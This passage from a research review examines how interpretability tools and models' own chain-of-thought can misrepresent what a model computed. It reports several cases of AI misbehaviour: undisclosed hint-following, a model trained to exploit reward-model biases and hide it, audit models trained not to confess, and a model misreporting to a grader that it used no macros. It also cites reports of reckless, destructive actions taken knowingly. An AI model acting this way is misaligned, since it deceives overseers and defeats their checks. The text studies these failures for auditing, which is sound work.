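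If a scoring model assigns the description ten times the probability when given the altered text, the score is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Strong interventions can make any feature's effect obvious, so the researchers compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. Features with poor labels for where they fire tended to have slightly better labels for what they do.

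As with other interventions, the effect doesn't show that the model had reputation in mind whenever the feature fired.

### "Reasoning features" and the words that go with reasoning

Labels for whole behaviours are harder to check than labels for words. To find features for reasoning, researchers often compare worked solutions with ordinary text and pick the features whose activation differs most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They took the few tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted them into ordinary text. A few stray words like "wait" should not have activated a feature that tracked reasoning.

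The inserted tokens significantly raised the firing of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, but these figures include small effects. In the 14 combinations the paper reports in most detail, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had passed. Gemini 3 Pro wrote ordinary text meant to activate each feature, and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to activate it. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are strict, since a detector that is right most of the time would still fail if a determined search found exceptions. The result also doesn't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features. It is still good evidence that firing more on worked solutions is not enough to call any one of these a reasoning feature.

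Many of the 248 features responded to openers such as "Let's break down". The reasoning comes after the opener, so the label "reasoning" describes text that did not exist when the feature fired. The selection method makes this mistake more likely because it represents each passage by the feature's highest activation anywhere in it, so one early phrase can determine the value for the whole passage. Such a feature may still predict fairly well that reasoning will follow.

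### Putting a single activation into words

Some methods describe the model's state in one text, whereas a label describes a feature across many texts. Patchscopes and SelfIE insert an activation from the target model into a run of a describing model, which then completes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the describing model on LatentQA, a set of questions about activations whose answers researchers know from the original text. Models trained to answer such questions are also called activation oracles. Some of them first learn to reproduce the words that came before the activation.

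Patchscopes and SelfIE read only one activation, so they use no information from later tokens. LIT reads one layer's activations at every token, so its answer about token 5 can use information from token 50, as a two-way probe can. Giving LIT only the activations up to token 5 would prevent this.

Even a description of a single activation can credit the target model with a result it has not yet computed. If the describing model can read the question from an early layer's activation after "17 × 23", it can do the multiplication itself and report that the target is thinking of 391.

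### Whose knowledge is in the description?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the information in describing models' answers comes from the target model or from the describing models themselves. It first uses a common benchmark that asks for facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and describing model, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model, given the original text and no activations, also answered 64% correctly. With Ministral 8B, the text-only version did better than both methods.

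Another test used a model trained to reconstruct the original text from the activations of layer 15. Llama answered from the reconstruction and again averaged 64%. The benchmark therefore doesn't distinguish between two possibilities: LIT might have read facts out of the activations, or it might have worked out the text and answered from its own knowledge.

To separate them, the researchers trained the target on biographies of invented people. In one version, details such as nationality matched what the names suggested, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the details among the people and trained the target on those biographies instead, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers fitted the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. The describing model apparently based its answers on the names.

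When the details were invented and no one could guess them, both methods scored zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the target may not have retrieved the facts at the layers the methods read. In a later version of the experiment, a simple probe trained on the target's activations was right only about 25% of the time.

The reverse experiment avoids this problem. The describing model had learned the invented facts and the target had not, so a faithful description could not have contained them. Averaged over six kinds of fact, LIT was right 27% of the time, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts. Patchscopes scored 37% and 35%, respectively. Whether the target knew the facts made no visible difference for either method. Guessing accounts for part of these scores, because each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes gets several attempts.

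The describing model may also know published research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on parts of a model and describes their roles. One task concerned how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Without running any experiments, Claude could list the parts involved and the roles researchers had assigned to them, though it had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis.

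To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially once the shuffled results had more than 70% of the weight, so Claude was using at least some of the evidence. With less noise, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still recognize the pattern despite the noise.

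### Natural language autoencoders

LIT can train only on questions whose answers researchers already know. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder does not have this limit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target model. One turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$. The other, $R$, turns the description back into an activation, and training minimises

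$$\|h - R(z)\|^2.$$

A description is therefore good if $R$ can rebuild the activation from it. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

The copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text up to the activation's token, so neither the summaries nor the activation includes information from later text. But the prompt asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, so the describing model began by imitating plausible guesses about another model's processing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

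The finished descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. All these checks test claims about the text, which people can read, so they can't directly establish how often the descriptions are wrong about what the model was computing.

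Each description covers the model's internal state at one token, so comparing descriptions across tokens can help show when something appeared in that state. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return a wrong answer, 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's different result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that token and had not planned to deceive. A description of the finished transcript could easily have failed to show that difference.

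They also tested descriptions by editing them. After the first line of the carrot couplet, the description of Opus 4.6's state mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state at the newline. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The result shows that the model can use information about a rhyme at the newline, but not that it had already chosen "rabbit", since a describing model that recovered the first line could have guessed the rhyme.

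The method's main success in auditing raises the same question. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Auditing agents with access to the descriptions could find this root cause without seeing any of the training data. But the describing model had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained this knowledge. Whether the information came from the activation or from the copy may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it does matter for a claim that the model was thinking about reward models at a particular token. One control would be to give the same describing model activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentioned reward models.

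Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to detect whether a model suspected that it was being tested. The descriptions tended to mention testing less often when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. That is consistent with the model becoming less suspicious, but a describing model that had worked out the prompt would also have reacted to the added realism. The researchers got better evidence by adding or subtracting a direction inside the model that is associated with testing. Mentions of testing became more common when they added it and rarer when they subtracted it, even on tests where the model's output never mentioned being tested.

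### Training a model to describe itself

If a describing model works better when it resembles the target, a copy of the target is the natural choice. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the target fixed, trained copies of it and other models on the same explanations, and compared them.

Their first task was to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. Another model rated how well the descriptions matched existing labels, on a scale from 0 to 100:

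| Describing model | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations aligned beforehand | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 |

The copy's advantage seems to come from having activations in a format similar to the target's. In the table, an older related model did just as well, and the larger model made up most of its deficit once the researchers had taught it to convert the target's activations into its own format. The researchers attribute the advantage to the copy's privileged access to its own internals, but these results suggest something less like introspection.

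The training labels came from Neuronpedia. They were noisy enough that the trained copy's descriptions predicted when features fired slightly better than the labels did. The copy takes only a feature's direction as input, but if a label was based on text after the token where the feature fired, which the model had not yet processed, the copy learns to repeat that mistake.

The other two tasks used measured results, which avoids that problem. In the first, the describing model had to predict how the target's answer would change after activation patching. Qwen3 8B predicted its own results exactly in 64% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen's in 54%. In the second, the describing model had to predict how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint such as "Hint: B" were removed. Qwen was correct about itself in 83% of cases, and Llama was correct about Qwen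 in 58%. Without training, Qwen's accuracy was only 5% on the first task and 9% on the second.

In the hint task, however, the describing model receives only the question and the hint, not the target's activations, so it does not read any of the target's internal states. A copy of Qwen can still predict the target's behaviour well by working out how it would answer without the hint, because the original would probably answer the same way.

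## Reasons a model gives for its own answer

A chatbot can describe itself without special training when a user asks for its reasons. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Both kinds of text look like accounts of how the model reached its answer, but whether they are depends on when that answer became fixed.

Suppose a user asks whether 221 is a prime number, and the model says no, because 13 × 17 = 221. The reason is correct, but it could relate to the answer in three ways:

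- Explanation after the answer: the model writes "no", the user asks why, and only then does the model come up with the factors.
- Reasoning before a settled answer: the model writes the multiplication first, but would have answered "no" without it.
- Reasoning that produces the answer: the model would probably have said "yes" if it had answered at once, and finding the factors changed that.

Say a model is given a question $x$, writes out reasoning $r$, and then answers "no". If the answer was settled before the reasoning, the probability of "no" might be 0.97 given $x$ alone and 0.98 given both $x$ and $r$. If the reasoning produced the answer, that probability might instead rise from 0.30 to 0.98. The text can be identical in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it which one happened. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points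 out that reasoning that comes before an answer did not necessarily cause it.

A post-hoc rationale is a reason that did not produce the answer, whether the model wrote it before or after answering. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes this fault from steps that sound coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

### Explaining an answer already given

A model that explains an earlier answer has the question and the answer in its input. It can also use attention to read the states it stored while working out the answer. It could therefore, in principle, report accurately how it reached the answer, but it can usually write a convincing explanation from the question and the answer alone.

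Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word. According to their attribution graph, the model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other looked up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the graph shows a rough estimate instead of carrying.

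Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made its answers right.

The suffix test works here too. A researcher could change 95 to 85 in the transcript and ask the model how it got 85. The edit doesn't change the states in which the model computed the sum, because they come before the answer. If the model now explains how it arrived at 85, its explanation comes from the text and not from the computation. If it objects that the sum is 95, it may have read its earlier states or just added the numbers again.

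People also give reasons of this kind. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently explained their behaviour but left out what had influenced it. In later experiments on "choice blindness", researchers had people choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. Most people missed the swap, and many explained why they liked the face they had rejected.

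A model's later explanation can also leave out reasoning that changed its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The answers shifted accordingly, but the models rarely disclosed the reason. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, the disclosure rate was 17.9% for Qwen3-235B, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0% for Qwen3-8B. When it was plausible, the rate rose to 35.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.2% for Qwen3-8B.

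### Working backward from a hint

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also be post-hoc. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The model can't calculate a cosine like this directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and agreed with the user. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76.

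The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and from the multiplication by 5 that was still to come. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to the suggested answer. It used only information it already had, because the 4 was in the prompt, but its text reversed the order by presenting the 0.8 as evidence for the 4.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved the model away from 0.8. The researchers also varied the user's suggestion, and each time the reasoning led to the new number. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. The researchers could therefore tell the two cases apart by varying the suggestion, without looking inside the model.

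The researchers chose these prompts because they expected a result like this, so the experiment does not show how common the behaviour is. Their graphs also treat attention as fixed, so the graphs cannot explain why the model used the hint. Without a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have.

### Hints that models follow but do not mention

Larger studies of hints don't use a graph. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarises their result by saying that the added text significantly shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention it.

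One hint is a black square next to an answer option. In Chua and Evans (2025), *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, the prompt begins with easy questions in which a black square marks the correct option. The real question then has a square next to an option that may be wrong. Other studies used a professor's supposed opinion, or an answer hidden in the formatting code of the prompt. The share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint varied widely:

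| Study | Model | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans, black square | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% |
| Chua and Evans, black square | Qwen reasoning model | 17% |
| Chua and Evans, black square | DeepSeek-R1 | 25% |
| Chua and Evans, black square | Gemini reasoning model | 35% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, several hints | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| *Lie to Me*, several hints | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |

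*Lie to Me* (2026) attributes the difference between its figure and that of Chen and colleagues to more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model. The percentages therefore depend as much on the test as on the model. But even by the most favourable count, DeepSeek-R1 did not mention the hint in about one in four of the answers it had changed.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily post-hoc. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that it may only be incomplete, since a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. They repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of those answers changed in many settings, and 60% did in one setting.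 In those cases the hint had influenced the reasoning and the reasoning had influenced the answer, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. If $c$ of a model's $n$ hinted answers mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen answers does is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the probability that at least one of 16 answers mentioned it was about 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and below 0.5 for the other two models. For black squares and formatting code, extra answers made little difference. A model can score high on this test while rarely mentioning the hint. One that mentions it in a tenth of its answers would score about $1 - 0.9^{16} = 0.81$, but a user normally reads only one answer. The test does show that a model that omits the hint in one answer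 may mention it in another, at least when the hint comes from a person.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

Models also rationalise answers when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X.

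One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about the two hemispheres and said no in 198 of 200 responses. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200. In one of those responses, it argued that places so far apart can't meaningfully be south of each other. Each argument sounds plausible alone, and readers can see the fault only by comparing the two.

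*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model may give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run proves little. Arcuschin and colleagues sampled each question ten times. They counted a pair of questions as rationalisation only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched its general bias towards yes or no on that kind of question. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini rationalised on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small reasoning budget, on 0.04%.

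Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may then honestly lead it to the wrong answer. But probes showed that the bias was partly present in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

The low rates for the better models are also ambiguous. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests of this kind depend on catching mistakes. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the tests detect less even if the models' reasoning is no more faithful.

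### Reading the answer before the reasoning

A more direct way to find out when a model settled on an answer is to look for the answer in its activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activation at the colon, before the model had written anything. The probe's direction was the average activation before a "yes" minus the average before a "no". Averaged over the five models, the results were:

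| Task | AUROC of the probe | Gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether a sports claim is plausible | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

The probe did best on tasks where reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. But like probes for future text, it was trained on labels taken from the model's later output, so it may have inferred a conclusion that the model had not yet reached.

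Cox and colleagues tested for a causal effect by adding the probe's direction to the model's activations. This flipped answers much more often than equally large changes in random directions, especially in the larger models. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, the researchers added the direction at every token after the colon, so they were changing the model's activations while it reasoned. The result shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the original state at the colon had determined it.

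The researchers got better evidence by replacing the reasoning. When they replaced it with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly did not need their reasoning. When they substituted reasoning that led to the wrong conclusion, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly.

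Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through their reasoning on multiple-choice questions. At each point they predicted the final answer in three ways, all of which used only the reasoning so far:

- an attention probe read the model's activations;
- the model itself had to stop and choose an answer;
- another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and named an answer only if the reasoning seemed to have reached one.

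On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mainly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before Gemini could name the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of all three started near chance and rose together. The researchers measured the mismatch by how differently the probe's accuracy and Gemini's changed as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some mismatch remained even on the harder questions.

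Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" if the model keeps deliberating in writing without disclosing that it is already confident. Their design slightly overstates how much reasoning is performative, because Gemini had to judge whether the text had reached an answer, while the probe only had to pick the likeliest one. The probe may therefore detect only a leaning, and a model can lean towards an answer while still deliberating, just as a student can lean towards option B and still need to think.

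DeepSeek-R1 used phrases that signal a change of mind less often when the probe was confident throughout a response. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in the 215 responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident, and 4.5% in the other 307. But the timing of these phrases showed no consistent relation to when the probe's prediction changed, so an "aha" in the text is a poor guide to when the model changed its mind.

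### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Forcing an early answer can also show at what point in the reasoning the model's answer stopped changing. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter model, cutting off its reasoning after each sentence. On two sets of school science questions and one similar set, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

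The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20%. The model was clearly using the written reasoning, because it continued from the changed number and got 6%, which was not one of the options, then chose 4.67%.

A model's answer can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't make the answer more accurate. On a set of logic questions, cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more often than on any other task except the algebra problems, but the full reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Comparing a model's accuracy with and without reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether individual answers change.

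Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used early answers to find the turning point in three newer models. Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in its top answer after $i$ sentences of reasoning. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

If confidence goes from 0.20 to 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the second sentence, where it rises most. In gpt-oss-20b the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer tended to emerge abruptly. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning in that model, depending on the task, and after only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4 26B. Before the boundary, the models often held other answers with high confidence and then dropped them. These figures cover only traces in which reasoning had substantially raised the model's confidence, so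 they exclude questions the model could answer at once.

The researchers then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. They deleted everything after the boundary when they changed numbers in the text up to it, and left the earlier text intact when they changed numbers after it.

| Numbers changed | Answer survived changes before the boundary | Answer survived changes after it |
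|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little to no influence on the answer. This is an overstatement, because changing half of the numbers in the later text overturned 28% of the answers. The comparison also favours their conclusion, because the model still had the intact early reasoning when the later text was damaged, but had no later text in which to detect damage to the early reasoning.

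Much of the later text consists of checking. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but it could have changed the answer if there had been a mistake. A researcher could test whether a model's checks have any effect by inserting a mistake before the boundary, letting the model continue, and counting how often it corrects the mistake.

The boundary can be identified only in hindsight, like the commitment step in diffusion models, because the largest rise isn't known until the reasoning has ended. Probes that read only the text so far can estimate it. When tested on the kind of problems it was trained on, a probe for gpt-oss-20b fired at the boundary or within two steps after it in 92% of traces, and too early in 6%.

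Unlike these experiments, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) starts with reasoning whose origin is certain. It creates this reasoning by telling a model the correct answer and asking for convincing steps that lead to it. For a more natural version, it adds a tentative hint and keeps the cases in which the model switches from a wrong answer to the hinted one without mentioning the hint. It removes the instruction or hint before running the detectors, so that they can't simply spot it. According to its title, detection based on metrics fails where models are wrong, which is where readers most need it.

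### When the reasoning has to do the work

The best-supported defence of written reasoning is that a model has trouble faking steps it needs. On algebra, logical deduction and graduate-level science, the answer was hard to predict before the model wrote its reasoning, or changed when researchers cut the reasoning. To test whether the model was hiding useful information in its choice of words, Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning, and performance stayed about the same. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no benefit, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the improvement from written reasoning.

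This defence covers fewer questions as models improve. Boppana and colleagues could decode answers to the same questions earlier in larger models, presumably because those models could recall more of the answers. Many choices that matter to a reader are also easy for a model. A model can follow a user's hint without a long calculation, so even when a hard problem requires it to write out reasoning, it doesn't have to mention why it trusted the user.

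A model can also lean toward an answer early without having settled on it. Boppana and colleagues, for example, asked a model what a line of code would print in Python 3. At first the probe predicted the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. A researcher who had read the activations at step 37 would have reported the wrong answer as settled. Before calling an answer settled, researchers should show that it stays the same through further reasoning, including reasoning against it.

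A reason can also be accurate when the model writes it after reaching the answer. If a model asked whether 221 is prime answers "no" because it has already factored 221 as 13 × 17, its later mention of the factors is accurate. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning do not always occur together. Reasoning was most likely to be unfaithful when the model's initial belief about the answer was weak, while answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning were mostly ones for which that belief was strong.

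### Whether a reason helps predict the model

A late explanation can therefore be true or false. One way to judge it is to test whether people, or another model, predict the answer better with the explanation than without it. Prediction is trivial, though, if the explanation states the answer, for example by ending "so the answer is B".

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, devised a correction. For each example, let $a$ be 1 if the observer predicts the model's answer from the question and the explanation together, and 0 otherwise. Let $b$ be the same for the question alone. The explanation leaks if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation without the question. The score is the average gain in each group, with both groups counting equally:

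$$\mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\overline{(a-b)}_{\text{leaking}} + \overline{(a-b)}_{\text{not leaking}}\Big).$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the observer's accuracy by 20 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The plain average is a gain of 17 points, but the adjusted score, which gives the two groups equal weight, is 5. This corrects only partly for leakage, because explanations that restate the answer still raise their own group's average.

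Hase and colleagues compared a model that had its answer in the input when it wrote explanations with a similar model that had only the question. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the first model's explanations scored 4.3, the same as explanations by people, and the second's scored −15.8. On common-sense questions, the two models scored −1.3 and −7.1, and people scored 14.7. Knowing the answer seems to help because an explanation written without it may support a different answer from the one the model gives. But the score concerns only that one answer, so a skilful rationale can score well even if it has nothing to do with how the model decided.

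Mayne and colleagues avoid this by asking about new cases. A model might predict from a patient's details whether he has heart disease, and explain its prediction. An observer then has to guess what the same model will say about another patient who differs in one or two details. The observer knows the first answer with or without the explanation, so restating it is no help. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

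$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.25. Scores for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The researchers varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. They drew the same conclusion when they used the models' reasoning instead of the explanations.

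A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage could also come from shared habits, as when a copy of Qwen predicted the original's answers without seeing its activations. A model that tends to give weight to a patient's age may also tend to mention age in its explanations, without having observed how it reached its answer.

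Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The second choice shows that the stated principle had not determined the first, which a reader could not tell from the first answer alone.

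An explanation can also predict a model's answers perfectly and still misdescribe its steps. Both the school method of addition and the pair of paths that Lindsey and colleagues found imply that Claude 3.5 Haiku will answer 85 to 57 + 28. A researcher could tell the two methods apart from the answers alone only by using sums on which they lead to different mistakes.

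## What a safety audit should require

Before releasing a model, a developer may audit it by searching for harmful habits or aims that ordinary tests miss. Auditors now use most of the tools described so far, including dictionaries, probes, attribution graphs, descriptions of activations and the model's own reasoning. Some audit questions are about the model in general, such as whether it has a hidden aim. Others are about a particular moment, such as whether the model knew at the time that it was breaking a rule. Researchers have mostly tested the tools on the general questions.

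### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and measure whether an auditor can find it. Marks and colleagues built a well-known example in 2025, the reward-model exploiter that Anthropic later used to test natural language autoencoders. The exploiter's training data included documents about an invented academic paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the exploiter to act on 47 of these biases and conceal this. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit the biases.

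In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) expanded the game to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with the help of one extra tool, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
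|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Many varied raw texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many varied openings for the model's replies, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without using the model's internals. Tools that did use them, such as activation oracles, helped with some models, mainly those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, because the agent used it too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis.

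The goal of these games is to find out what a model has learned. A learned habit isn't tied to one token, so a tool can use evidence from any layer and any later text. It can therefore do well in every game and still be wrong about when a model had a piece of information.

### Three claims about a moment

Published audits make claims about particular moments. In the rigged calculator case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed the wrong result as it gave its answer and had not planned to deceive. Each description came from one activation at one layer, so the method can support a claim about what the model represented at the answer. It gives weaker support for the claim that the model had no earlier plan, because descriptions often miss things. In another evaluation, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but descriptions of the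 tokens right next to that statement did not mention the suspicion.

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a training task, but it wrote a script that used one. At the top of the script, it set a variable stating that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead the grader. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural language autoencoders*, says that the model was "internally thinking about how to avoid detection".

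The method could support a claim that the model represented a grader at a given token, but the choice of token matters. If the description over the variable mentioned a trick before any macro had appeared, the model may have been planning the violation. After the macro, the describing model might infer a trick from the text alone, as any competent reader would. The best evidence that such descriptions capture something a model uses comes from a toy task with Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers edited the description at one token so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the edit into a change to the activation, and got odd numbers more often. That result makes the reading of Mythos Preview more plausible, but it doesn't test that reading.

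The broadest claim is in Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5. It says the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user and is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them", where "while" makes this a claim about the model's awareness at the time it acts.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder used on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". If Anthropic read Mythos 5 in the same way during the action, the readings used no later text and could show that a feature with such a label was active at the time. But a feature for wrongdoing may respond to the topic rather than to the model's own conduct. An audit could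 test this by repeating the task with explicit permission for the action. If the feature stayed just as active, it would be poor evidence that the model recognised a transgression.

### What each question allows

An audit can avoid many of these problems by deciding which kind of question it is asking before it chooses a tool.

| Question | What the explainer may read | What else the answer needs |
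|---|---|---|
| Which transcripts should a person read? | Everything | Error rates on complete transcripts |
| What led to this outcome? | Everything, including the outcome | Ablation of the supposed causes |
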